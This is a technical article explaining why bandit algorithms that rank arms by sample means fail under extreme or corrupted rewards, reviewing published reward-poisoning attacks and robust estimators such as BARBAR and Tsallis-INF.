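# Bandit algorithms under extreme reward outliers: why the sample mean fails and which robust estimators replace it

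## Bandit algorithms and the sample mean

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options whose rewards are unknown at the start. Each choice gives some information about the chosen option but does not reveal what rewards the others would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler in front of a row of machines has to decide which one to play each time. William Thompson described the problem in 1933 because he objected to medical trials that kept assigning treatments without using the evidence accumulating about them. Large technology companies now use bandit algorithms to recommend news, set prices and place ads, as Lattimore and Szepesvári note in *Bandit Algorithms*, a standard textbook.

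Most standard bandit algorithms compare options by the average reward each has given so far. A single corrupted reward, if large enough, can shift this average by any amount and make the wrong option look best. Replacing the average with a robust estimator, which tolerates some bad values, fixes this problem but has drawbacks.

### Arms, gaps and regret

Suppose a news site has three candidate headlines for one article. It shows each visitor one headline and records how many minutes the visitor spends reading. Each headline is an *arm*, showing a headline once is a *pull*, and the minutes spent reading are the *reward*.

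A bandit problem has K arms and T rounds. In round t the algorithm pulls one arm, I_t, and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier rounds. The distributions stay the same throughout, which makes this a *stochastic* bandit. Arm i has a mean reward μ_i, unknown to the algorithm, and μ_best is the largest of these means. The *gap* of arm i, Δ_i = μ_best − μ_i, is the average loss from pulling arm i once instead of the best arm.

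*Regret* adds these losses up. With N_i(T) for the number of pulls of arm i in T rounds, and E for the expected value,

R_T = T·μ_best − E[μ_{I_1} + … + μ_{I_T}] = Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i(T)].

Suppose the three headlines hold readers for 2.0, 1.7 and 1.0 minutes on average, so the gaps are 0, 0.3 and 1.0. An algorithm that shows the 1.7-minute headline 300 times and the 1.0-minute headline 100 times over 10,000 visits has a regret of 300 × 0.3 + 100 × 1.0 = 190 minutes. Choosing headlines at random would give a regret of about 4,330 minutes. The formula uses the means of the arms, not the minutes that particular visitors spent. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this quantity the pseudo-regret and prefer it because random variation in individual draws is roughly √T, which would hide the much smaller loss from bad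 choices.

How regret grows with T matters more than its size at any one moment. An algorithm fails if its regret grows linearly, because it keeps losing a fixed amount per round on average. If regret grows more slowly than T, the share of pulls that go to the best arm tends to 100%. The best achievable rate is logarithmic. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does well on every problem in a broad class must pull each inferior arm at least about ln T / D times, where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how easy it is to distinguish that arm's reward distribution from the best arm's.

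Roughly, an algorithm can safely neglect an arm only once it has enough data to rule out that the arm is the best one and has just had a bad run. After s pulls, the chance of such a misleading run is around e^(−s·D). Neglecting the best arm loses reward proportional to T, so the chance of doing it has to be as small as 1/T, which takes s ≈ ln T / D pulls. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, D is about 0.02 and the inferior arm needs about 49 ln T pulls, or some 450 in 10,000 rounds.

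### The running mean and epsilon-greedy

The obvious estimate of an arm's mean is the *sample mean*, the average of the rewards that the arm has paid. An algorithm doesn't need to store those rewards. It keeps two numbers per arm, the current mean and the count n of pulls, and after each new reward it applies

new mean = old mean + (reward − old mean) / n,

where n includes the new pull. If nine visitors averaged 2.0 minutes and the tenth reads for 3, the mean moves by 1/10 of the difference, to 2.1. Every reward has the same weight, 1/n, and the size of the step is proportional to how far the reward lies from the old mean, with no upper limit.

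Always pulling the arm with the highest sample mean can fail even when all the data are good. Lattimore and Szepesvári use the pair of arms above in an exercise on this greedy rule, which pulls each arm once and then always follows the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the greedy rule never pulls the better arm again. With probability at least 0.2, it therefore loses an average of 0.1 per round, and its expected regret grows linearly.

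Epsilon-greedy fixes this with random pulls. It first pulls each arm once. In every later round t, with probability ε_t, the *exploration rate*, it pulls an arm chosen uniformly at random from all K; otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest sample mean. A constant rate ε keeps the estimates of all arms improving, but the random pulls keep adding regret, which settles at (ε/K)·Σ_i Δ_i per round. Total regret therefore grows linearly. For the three headlines with ε = 0.1, it grows by 0.043 minutes per visitor, or about 430 minutes for every 10,000 visitors.

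The remedy is to let the rate decay, usually as ε_t = min{1, cK/t} for some constant c. The expected number of random pulls between rounds t and 2t is then about cK ln 2, whatever the value of t. With three arms and c = 5, that is about ten random pulls between rounds 1,000 and 2,000, and about ten between rounds 100,000 and 200,000, so the total over T rounds grows like ln T. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that total regret is also logarithmic for rewards between 0 and 1 under the schedule cK/(d²t), provided c is large enough and d is no larger than the smallest gap.

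That condition is awkward because nobody knows the smallest gap in advance. In their simulations (seven problems with 0-or-1 rewards, 100,000 pulls each, averaged over 100 runs), a well-tuned epsilon-greedy was almost always the best policy they tried. But it got worse quickly when c was off, and no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems.

### UCB and the bound behind its bonus

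UCB, short for *upper confidence bound*, explores without any randomness of its own. It pulls each arm once, and in every later round it pulls the arm with the largest value of

sample mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The sum is the arm's *index*, and the square root is its *bonus*. The bonus shrinks as an arm collects pulls and creeps upward, through ln t, while an arm waits. An arm can therefore earn a pull either because it has paid well or because little is known about it.

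The exact form of the bonus comes from a bound on how far a sample mean can stray. A random reward X with mean μ is *sub-Gaussian* with constant σ if

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this with equality, so the condition says in effect that the tails of X are no heavier than that normal distribution's. Any reward confined to an interval [a, b] satisfies it with σ = (b − a)/2. If an arm's n rewards are independent and all meet the condition, then for every x ≥ 0

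P(sample mean ≥ μ + x) ≤ exp(−n x² / (2σ²)),

and the same holds for falling short of μ by x. The proof is short. Averaging n independent rewards divides the constant σ by √n, and applying Markov's inequality to the exponential of the error, with the best choice of λ, gives the result. It is a strong bound. With σ = 1 and n = 100, the chance of overshooting by half a unit is below 4 in a million. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 4 in 100 for an error of that size in either direction.

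Inverting the bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies below the sample mean plus σ√(2 ln(1/δ) / n). UCB uses this added term as its bonus. Rewards between 0 and 1 have σ = 1/2, so setting δ = t⁻⁴ gives a bonus of √(2 ln t / n). For general σ, the same δ gives 2σ√(2 ln t / n). Choosing another power of t for δ changes only the constant. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses 3σ√(ln t / n).

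In the headline example, we generously assume that reading times are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. We also assume that in round 1,000 the sample means equal the true means and the pull counts are as follows.

| Headline | Sample mean | Pulls so far | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 800 | 0.26 | 2.26 |
| B | 1.7 | 150 | 0.61 | 2.31 |
| C | 1.0 | 50 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

UCB shows headline B, although A has the better average. If the averages stay the same, about 25 more pulls of B shrink its bonus enough that UCB switches back to A.

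This leads to logarithmic regret because UCB rarely pulls an inferior arm. It pulls an inferior arm i only if the best arm's sample mean is too low by more than its bonus, arm i's sample mean is too high by more than its bonus, or arm i has had so few pulls that its bonus still exceeds half the gap Δ_i. For any given pull count, each of the two misestimates has probability at most t⁻⁴ in round t, and these probabilities add up to a small constant over all rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus drops below half the gap after 8 ln T / Δ_i² pulls. Auer and colleagues therefore bound the regret by Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i, summed over the inferior arms, plus a constant that doesn't depend on T. Epsilon-greedy with a decaying rate relies on the same bound on misestimates. Its random pulls give every arm a number of samples that grows like ln t, which is just enough for the probability of ranking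 two arms wrongly to fall like a power of 1/t.

All of this assumes that each of the n rewards in the average comes from the arm's own distribution, with the same mean μ and tails no heavier than σ allows, and that the algorithm knows σ or an upper limit on it. Even the exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, is not sub-Gaussian for any σ, and real reading times may well be closer to exponential than to normal. The bound does not apply to an average in which even one value came from somewhere else, such as a logging error.

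UCB cannot detect this because its bonus depends only on the round number and the pull count. An extreme reward shifts the sample mean and still narrows the bonus, since it adds one to the pull count. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that if the best arm's index falls below that arm's true mean, the algorithm may stop pulling it and suffer linear regret. The bound that keeps this event rare no longer holds when the data are corrupted.

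### Clean and observed rewards

When rewards can be wrong, each pull has a *clean reward*, which the arm really produced, and an *observed reward*, which the algorithm receives. In the version of the problem that Niss and Tewari (2019) describe in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, the environment draws the clean reward, the algorithm picks an arm, an adversary who can see both chooses the observed reward, and the algorithm learns only the observed reward. The adversary need not be a person, and their examples include careless survey answers, malware that clicks on ads, and activity monitors that mistake vigorous arm movements for running. A review they cite found that between 1% and 30% of survey responses are careless, most often 8% to 12%.

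Regret is computed from clean rewards only. Suppose a visitor reads headline B for 1.7 minutes and leaves the page open overnight, so the site logs 480 minutes but gains only 1.7 minutes of reading. If regret were computed from the logged figures, the algorithm with the 190 minutes of regret above would score about −288, as if it had beaten the best possible policy. Niss and Tewari reject regret on observed rewards because unlimited corruption can make it arbitrarily negative, whatever the algorithm did. With clean rewards, the formula Σ_i Δ_i · E[N_i(T)] still holds, and corruption affects regret only by changing which arms the algorithm pulls.

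The *attack rate* ρ is the probability that a reward is corrupted or, in some models, the share of rewards that are corrupted. Many papers, including Niss and Tewari's, write it as ε, which is easy to confuse with the exploration rate ε_t of epsilon-greedy. The algorithm's designer chooses ε_t, which is unrelated to ρ.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians have a simple measure of how much corruption an estimate can bear. The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the values that, if someone replaced them with arbitrary numbers, could push the estimate arbitrarily far. It needs no probability theory, only a list of numbers. Take five reading times:

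1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9.

For five values with a mean and median of 2.0, replacing a 2.9 with 480 raises the mean to 97.4 but leaves the median, the middle value in sorted order, at 2.0. A large enough replacement can move the mean by any amount. One bad value is enough to do this in a list of any length, so the mean's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad values that can move it without limit, is 1/n for n values. This fraction shrinks to zero as n grows. More data doesn't protect the mean from a single bad value, although that value must be larger to cause the same shift.

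Replacing two of five values with 480 leaves the median at one of the original values. A third replacement makes the median 480, so it breaks down. For long lists, the median's breakdown point approaches one half. No sensible estimate of an arm's typical reward can do better, because when bad values outnumber good ones, there is no way to tell from the list alone which group is real.

For a bandit algorithm, though, a high breakdown point is only a minimum requirement, because it guarantees that the estimate stays finite but not that it stays accurate. Replacing the two smallest reading times, 1.2 and 1.6, with 480 moves the median from 2.0 to 2.9. That error is small compared with the mean's, but it is three times the gap between the two best headlines, so an algorithm using the median could rank them in the wrong order.

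## How one extreme reward misleads UCB and epsilon-greedy

A single corrupted reward does lasting damage because it lowers one arm's sample mean, and the algorithm then stops pulling that arm. The algorithm therefore never collects the rewards that would bring the mean back up.

If one of the n rewards in an arm's sample mean is off by M, the mean is off by M/n. More data from that arm would shrink the error, but a bandit algorithm gathers most of its data from arms that already look good. When the error makes the best arm look bad, the algorithm rarely pulls that arm, so the error shrinks slowly.

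### A reward of −1,000

Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 1 and 0, so the gap is 1, and every clean reward equals its arm's mean. The best arm's first nine pulls give 1 each. The tenth clean reward is also 1, but the algorithm observes −1,000. This error of M = 1,001 lowers the arm's sample mean by 1,001/10, from 1 to −99.1. The other arm's sample mean is 0, so both algorithms now rank it first.

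UCB returns to the best arm only when the bonus makes up the difference of 99.1. The arm's pull count stays at 10, so its bonus, √(2 ln t / 10), can grow only through ln t. Meanwhile, the other arm gets all the pulls, and its own bonus shrinks to almost nothing. UCB therefore switches back when √(0.2 ln t) = 99.1, which means ln t ≈ 49,100. This happens at about round e^49,100, a number with more than 21,000 digits. Even with the wider bonus 3σ√(ln t / n) that Jun and colleagues use, and σ = 1, UCB doesn't switch back until about round e^10,900.

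Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus, so it returns to the best arm only through random pulls. The ten observed rewards add up to −991, so the best arm needs 991 more clean rewards of 1 to bring its mean back to 0. With a constant ε = 0.1 and two arms, the chance of a random pull of the best arm is 0.05 per round, so 991 such pulls take about 19,800 rounds. Over those rounds the algorithm loses about 18,800 units of reward, compared with about 1,000 without the corrupted reward.

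The decaying rate ε_t = min{1, 10K/t} gives epsilon-greedy logarithmic regret on clean data, but it also makes recovery practically impossible. The chance of a random pull of the best arm in round t is 10/t, so the arm gets about 10 ln(t′/t) random pulls between round t and a later round t′. For 991 pulls, t′ must be about 10^43 times t. A computer making a billion choices a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^27.

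An error of 1,001 is far more than UCB needs to go wrong. After an error of M in the best arm's nth reward, the arm's mean lies M/n − Δ below the other arm's. UCB stays away from it until at least round T if this difference exceeds the bonus √(2 ln T / n), or in other words if

M > nΔ + √(2n ln T).

For epsilon-greedy, M has to exceed Δ times the number of times the best arm has been pulled by round T, including random pulls. The table gives the smallest error in the tenth reward that keeps each algorithm from going back to the best arm before the run ends.

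| Algorithm | Run of 1 million rounds | Run of 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 27 | 30 |
| Epsilon-greedy, rate 20/t | 118 | 187 |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant rate 0.1 | 50,000 | 50 million |

UCB is the most fragile of the three. Making the run a thousand times longer adds only about 4 to the error needed to mislead it, because that error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the run length. Constant random exploration protects best against a single extreme reward, but its regret grows linearly on clean data.

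A single outlier is most dangerous early in a run, when each average includes only a few values. If the best arm has already had 10,000 clean pulls, an error has to exceed 10,000 to push its mean below the other arm's.

### Why upward outliers cost less

Suppose instead that the worse arm's first nine rewards are 0 and its tenth is +1,000. Its sample mean jumps to 100, and both algorithms immediately start to favor it. Every further pull returns 0, so the sample mean after n pulls is 1,000/n, which falls below the better arm's mean of 1 only once n passes 1,000. The mistake takes about 990 more pulls to correct, each adding 1 to the regret.

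In general, the algorithm needs about M/Δ pulls to dilute the error and loses Δ on each, so its regret is about M regardless of the gap Δ. UCB first returns to the best arm somewhat sooner, after about 500 pulls, because that arm's bonus grows while it goes unpulled. UCB then alternates between the two arms, and the worse arm still gets roughly 1,000 pulls in the first 2,000 rounds.

Over a million rounds, UCB loses about 1,000 units of reward from an upward error of 1,000 on the worse arm, but nearly a million from an equal downward error on the best arm. It corrects the first error by continuing to pull the worse arm, but the second persists because it stops pulling the best arm. The other two combinations do little harm, since a huge positive reward on the best arm keeps UCB pulling that arm and a huge negative reward on the worse arm reduces exploration.

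The same asymmetry exists in a milder form in clean data. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that when an algorithm uses past rewards to choose what to sample, every arm's sample mean is on average too low or, at best, correct, provided two conditions hold. Raising an arm's average must never make the algorithm less likely to choose that arm, and the rewards of an arm it passes over must not affect which of the other arms it chooses. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and a refined version of UCB all satisfy both. The bias arises because an arm with a lucky start gets more pulls, which bring its average back towards the truth, while an arm with an unlucky start gets fewer pulls and its average stays low.

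Their smallest example has two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. The algorithm pulls each arm once, then in the third and last round pulls the arm with the higher average, or the first arm if they tie. If the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, their formulas give expected averages of 0.54 and 0.45 after the three rounds, both below the true means.

An unlucky start can also ruin a whole run. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound, the lowest possible average regret. For most continuous reward distributions, the chance that such an algorithm has regret proportional to T is roughly 1/T, which is about as high as logarithmic average regret allows. The most likely cause, as in the −1,000 example, is that the best arm does badly in its first few pulls and the algorithm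 seldom tries it again.

More exploration helps against this kind of bad luck. Fan and Glynn showed that if UCB explores (1 + b) times as much, the chance of a regret above x falls from about 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b). But corruption changes the odds. If 1% of rewards are corrupted, the chance that at least one of the best arm's first ten rewards is corrupted is 9.6%, however long the run is.

### How little deliberate corruption it takes

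An adversary can deliberately make an algorithm rarely pull an arm. Jun and colleagues first analyzed such attacks in 2018. Their adversary wants the algorithm to pull a particular inferior arm, the target. Like the adversary in Niss and Tewari's setting, it chooses each observed reward after seeing which arm was pulled and the clean reward. It doesn't know the arms' true means. They measure an attack by the total size of its changes to the rewards.

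They proved that an adversary can make either UCB or epsilon-greedy with a decaying rate pull the target arm in all but about log T rounds by changing rewards by a total of order log T. The total is so small because the adversary lowers the rewards of the other arms, and each success makes further pulls of those arms rarer. If it raised the target's rewards instead, it would have to do so nearly every time the algorithm pulled the target, which would be in nearly every round, and the total change would grow linearly with T. Against epsilon-greedy, the only pulls left to corrupt are the random ones. There are about log T of them per arm, and each needs an average change of little more than the gap.

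In the simulations, both arms gave normally distributed rewards, and the adversary tried to make the algorithm pull the worse one. Epsilon-greedy pulled that arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with the adversary present and in 6 rounds without it. UCB pulled it in all but 2 of 10 million rounds with the adversary and in 156 rounds without it. Most of the total change the adversary made to UCB's rewards came near the start, and the total then grew very slowly.

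Jun and colleagues found that an adversary who knows the length T of the run in advance can mislead UCB by changing the rewards by a total of order √(log T). They left open whether this is possible without knowing T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, proved that it is, up to much smaller factors, for both UCB and Thompson sampling, which draws a random value around each arm's sample mean and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Under this attack, either algorithm pulls each arm other than the adversary's target only about log log T times. For a million rounds, log log T is less than 3.

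In simulations against UCB with a million rounds, a gap of 1 and σ = 1, the later attack changed rewards by a total of 15.9, compared with 241.7 for the earlier one. The size of a single outlier needed to starve an arm is close to the lower figure. With the bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n) that both papers use, an outlier of size M starves an arm with n pulls through round T if M > nΔ + 3σ√(n ln T). The threshold is about 12 for an arm with one pull and about 18 for an arm with two, and no arm except the target had more than two pulls in these simulations.

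Zuo also proved a lower bound on how much an adversary must change the rewards in total. If UCB runs long enough on two arms and the total change is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(ln T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 the algorithm still pulls the best arm in more than one round in 26. The lower and upper bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. Against epsilon-greedy with a decaying exploration rate, the total change must be of order log T, so the method of Jun and colleagues is essentially optimal there. Epsilon-greedy is harder to mislead than UCB because, as the table above shows, its random pulls keep bringing in clean rewards that the adversary has to cancel one by one.

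### Attacks within realistic limits

These results all assume that the adversary can change any reward by any amount. Real systems are usually less exposed. For example, a film site accepts only ratings from one to five stars, and an outsider can open fake accounts but cannot change genuine users' ratings.

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who can only add fake records with rewards inside the valid range. No single record can then lower an arm's mean to −99, but many small errors can starve an arm of pulls as well as one large error can.

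The reason is how long UCB neglects an arm. If an arm has n records and its mean is d below the leader's, UCB with the standard bonus doesn't pull it again until about round e^(n·d²/2). In the example above, n was 10 and d was 99.1. An arm with 700 records and a mean only 0.2 below the leader's is also neglected until about round 1.2 million. Fake records lengthen the delay by lowering the mean and by raising n, which shrinks the bonus. The researchers proved a bound of this exponential form for UCB, then showed that the number of fake records needed to steer UCB, Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy grows more slowly than T.

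They tested this on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB gave the target 99.68% of its selections. The share was the same when the fake ratings arrived in batches of at most ten. When the same number of fake ratings arrived at random times, the target got 0.02%, so the manipulation depends heavily on timing.

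The analysis also confirms that the attack needs few fake records because the algorithm rarely shows the neglected films and so collects few genuine ratings of them. If genuine ratings arrive from elsewhere at a steady rate, even when the algorithm doesn't show those films, they dilute the fake ones, and the adversary may need a number of fake records proportional to T.

A follow-up, *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), restricts the adversary further. Companies often start a bandit algorithm on a log of past data, and here the adversary can add fake records only to that log, while all later rewards are genuine. Zeng, Poon and colleagues proved that the adversary can still make UCB choose the target in every later round with high probability. If the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, this takes on the order of K log T fake records. If the target's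 mean equals the lowest possible reward, it takes on the order of T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3), and they proved that no attack can succeed with fewer, apart from lower-order terms.

In the MovieLens test, the target was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669. When the log held five genuine ratings per film, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the start, for every run length and number of films tested.

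In the hard case, for ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and a million rounds, their formula gives about 124,000 fake records, an eighth of all the data. About two thirds of these have to be good ratings of the target, because nearly a million genuine bad ratings then dilute them. The rest lower the averages of the other nine arms. Limiting the size of rewards doesn't remove the weakness of the sample mean, but it forces an attacker to use many fake records instead of one, which someone might notice. Both papers test only algorithms that accept every record as genuine.

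### Corruption that recurs

The asymmetry between upward and downward outliers disappears once corruption recurs. Suppose each reward is corrupted with probability ρ, as in the model of Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, where a corrupted reward can have any size. If an arm has mean μ and its corrupted rewards average a, its sample mean no longer converges to μ but to

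(1 − ρ)μ + ρa.

If 1% of the best arm's rewards appear as −1,000 and the worse arm's rewards are unchanged, the best arm's sample mean converges to 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and the worse arm's to 0. If instead 1% of the worse arm's rewards appear as +1,000 and the best arm's are unchanged, the worse arm's mean converges to 10 and the best arm's to 1. With a single outlier, the algorithm's extra pulls of the worse arm diluted it, but here about one in every hundred pulls produces a new outlier, so further pulls don't bring the mean down.

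If the errors only lower the best arm's rewards or only raise the other arm's, the order of the two means reverses when the error rate ρ times the average error size exceeds the gap. With a gap of 1, errors averaging a little over 100 are enough at ρ = 1%, and a little over 1,000 at ρ = 0.1%. If the errors lower the best arm and raise the other, they need to be only half as large. If the errors can be arbitrarily large, the sample mean is unsafe at any positive error rate.

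More exploration, including the forced exploration that some robust estimators need, doesn't correct the sample mean's ranking of the arms, because further samples only reinforce the wrong order. With the means at −9.01 and 0, epsilon-greedy pulls the best arm only in its random rounds, and its average loss per round is 1 − ε/2. This is smallest at ε = 1, when the algorithm chooses entirely at random and loses 0.5 per round. UCB does worse. Because it relies on the corrupted means, it pulls the best arm less and less often, and its loss per round approaches 1. In simulations with outliers of up to 1,800, Guan and colleagues found linear regret for both algorithms.

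Corruption can also affect all arms equally. Suppose 1% of visitors to each headline leave the page open overnight, and the site logs 480 minutes for each of them. All the sample means rise by nearly the same amount, so their long-run order stays correct. But the observed reading times now have a standard deviation of about 48 minutes, while the two best headlines differ by 0.3 minutes. A UCB bonus designed for σ = 1 is far too small, and the early averages depend mostly on which headline happened to get an overnight visitor first.

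Fan and Glynn analysed a milder version of this mismatch, in which rewards are normally distributed but the best arm's rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes. They proved that expected regret can then grow as a power of T instead of as ln T, and that the exponent approaches 1 as the mismatch grows.

Zuo showed that constant random exploration does work when the total size of all the errors, C, grows more slowly than T. If the algorithm pulls every arm with at least a small fixed probability p in each round, the sample means recover after on the order of C/(pΔ) rounds. In the −1,000 example, C is 1,001 and p is 0.05, which gives the same 20,000 rounds as before. Zuo proved that such an algorithm can be designed to collect a share of the best possible reward arbitrarily close to 100%, although its regret remains linear. When a fixed share of rewards is corrupted, C grows in proportion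 to T, and the errors arrive as fast as the random pulls can dilute them.

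## Limits on how often, how much and how heavy-tailed

Researchers call bandit algorithms robust under three different assumptions. Some assume that extreme rewards are genuine and limit only how heavy the tails are. Some assume that a few rewards are false and limit the total size of the errors. Others limit how often errors occur, but not their size. An algorithm designed for one assumption can fail under another. As a test case, suppose an arm's rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm observes a reward of 1,000,000 from it.

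### Heavy tails

Under the heavy-tail assumption, the reward of a million is a genuine draw from the arm's distribution and counts toward its mean. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) drop the sub-Gaussian condition and require only that E[|X|^p] ≤ u for some 1 < p ≤ 2. When p = 2, the variance is finite. By Markov's inequality, a reward of x or more has probability at most u/x^p. With p = 2 and u = 1,000,000, a reward of a million or more occurs at most once in a million pulls on average.

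An extreme reward can determine which arm is best even if it is rare. An arm that gives a reward of 1,000,000 with probability one in a million, and otherwise 0, has a mean of 1, so it is better than an arm that always gives 0.9. An algorithm that discards the 1,000,000 as an error estimates the first arm's mean as 0 and wrongly settles on the second.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a finite variance is enough for regret of order Σ_i ln T / Δ_i, the same order as for sub-Gaussian rewards, if the algorithm replaces the sample mean with an estimator made for heavy tails. When moments are finite only up to some order p below 2, the regret is still logarithmic in T, but 1/Δ_i becomes 1/Δ_i^(1/(p−1)), which is 1/Δ_i² at p = 1.5. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this order. Their hard case, for a gap of 0.01 and p = 2, has two arms whose rewards are either 50 or 0. One arm gives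 50 in four of every 10,000 pulls on average and the other in two, so the means are 0.02 and 0.01. Only the rare rewards of 50 distinguish the arms, and both arms have a median of 0.

It may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether an extreme value is genuine. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) gives the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by counting dead mites by hand. For an average count of 100, the usual light-tailed model of counts (the Poisson distribution) predicts a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation in published counts is more than 200. The excess could come from real variation, miscounting or both, and the counts don't show which.

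Basu and colleagues therefore allow for both heavy tails and corruption, with clean rewards of finite variance and a share of arbitrary false ones. They point out that Huber's estimator, with the settings that Bubeck and colleagues chose for heavy tails, is not robust to corruption. Heavy-tail methods typically admit larger rewards as an arm's pull count grows, so that genuine extreme rewards eventually count, but this also lets in false ones. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) notes that most work on heavy tails in linear contextual bandits, where an arm's mean depends linearly on observed features, still does not cover corruption.

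### A budget for the total error

Click fraud and fake reviews motivated the model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). All rewards lie between 0 and 1, both before and after corruption. In each round, the adversary sees every arm's clean reward and the probability that the algorithm will choose each arm, and may change any of the rewards before the algorithm draws an arm. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the total over all rounds may not exceed a budget C, which the algorithm doesn't know.

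A budget does not limit how often the adversary can change rewards. With C = 1,000, the adversary can turn 1,000 rewards from 1 into 0, or shift a million rewards by 0.001 each. The reward of 1,000,000 lies far outside the permitted range. Even if it were allowed, it alone would require a budget of about a million.

Lykouris and colleagues start from *active arm elimination*, a relative of UCB. It pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good once that arm's confidence interval lies entirely below another's. An adversary can get the best arm dropped by corrupting on the order of log T rounds at the start. If the algorithm knew C, it could add C/n to the half-width of each interval, because errors that total C move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. But the wider intervals would delay the elimination of bad arms, and so add regret, even when every reward was clean.

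Their algorithm runs about log T copies of elimination in parallel, each with its own data, and uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) in each round. If the total corruption C is 1,000, copy 10 is used in about one round in 1,024, so it receives about one unit of corruption, which slightly wider confidence intervals can absorb. Whenever a copy drops an arm, all faster copies (those used more often) drop it too. The fast copies find a good arm early if the data are clean, and the slow ones correct their mistakes if the data are corrupted. But until a slow copy has enough data to drop a bad arm, the fast ones may pull that arm about C times for each pull by the slow copy. The corruption therefore multiplies the usual regret, giving a term of order KC·Σ_i 1/Δ_i, up to logarithms.

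Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, made the corruption term in the regret additive instead of multiplicative. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs whose lengths grow roughly fourfold. At the start of each epoch it estimates every arm's gap using only the previous epoch's rewards, then pulls each arm about λ/(estimated gap)² times in random order, where λ is a logarithmic factor. It never drops an arm, so it keeps sampling a good arm that has looked bad. Its regret is of order KC + Σ_i ln T / Δ_i, again up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms, a million rounds and gaps of about 0.003 (the hardest for that run length), it tolerates around 316 completely false rounds without a change in the order of its regret.

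The factor K arises because the adversary can use its whole budget in one epoch to make bad arms look good, which lengthens the next epoch. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes this factor by fixing the epoch lengths in advance, which reduces the corruption term to order C. Its version of the algorithm, BARBAT, gives the spare pulls in each epoch to the arm that did best in the previous one. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reaches the same order with SAMBA, which doesn't require solving an optimization problem in each round.

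Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards and draws its arm at random in every round. It divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, so that each arm's estimated total loss is right on average, even if the arm is rarely chosen. It then sets the next probabilities to favor arms with low totals, subject to a penalty that keeps every probability above zero. The regret is logarithmic on clean data and of order √(KT) even if an adversary sets every loss.

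For a corruption budget C, *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) gives a corruption term of order √(C·Σ_i 1/Δ_i), up to logarithms. This term is not directly comparable with BARBAT's C because it applies to regret on the corrupted losses. Hu and Chen note that converting it to clean regret adds a term of order C.

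Any algorithm can be made to lose reward in proportion to C. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two arms whose mean rewards differ by 1 and an adversary who makes them look identical for the first C rounds. During those rounds the algorithm can only guess which arm is better, so it loses C/2 on average.

### One reward of a million against these bounds

The table gives the terms that grow with C, leaving out constants and logarithms. It assumes ten arms with a gap of 0.1 between the best arm and each of the others.

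| Algorithm | Corruption term in clean regret | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination | KC·Σ_i 1/Δ_i | 900,000 | 900 million |
| BARBAR | KC | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Tsallis-INF, BARBAT, SAMBA | C | 1,000 | 1 million |

The last column applies to a single false reward of a million. In a run of a million rounds, an algorithm that never pulls the best arm loses 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000. The smallest entry in that column is ten times as large, so even the worst possible algorithm satisfies the bound. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) call the existing bounds, all linear in C, unfit for large amounts of corruption.

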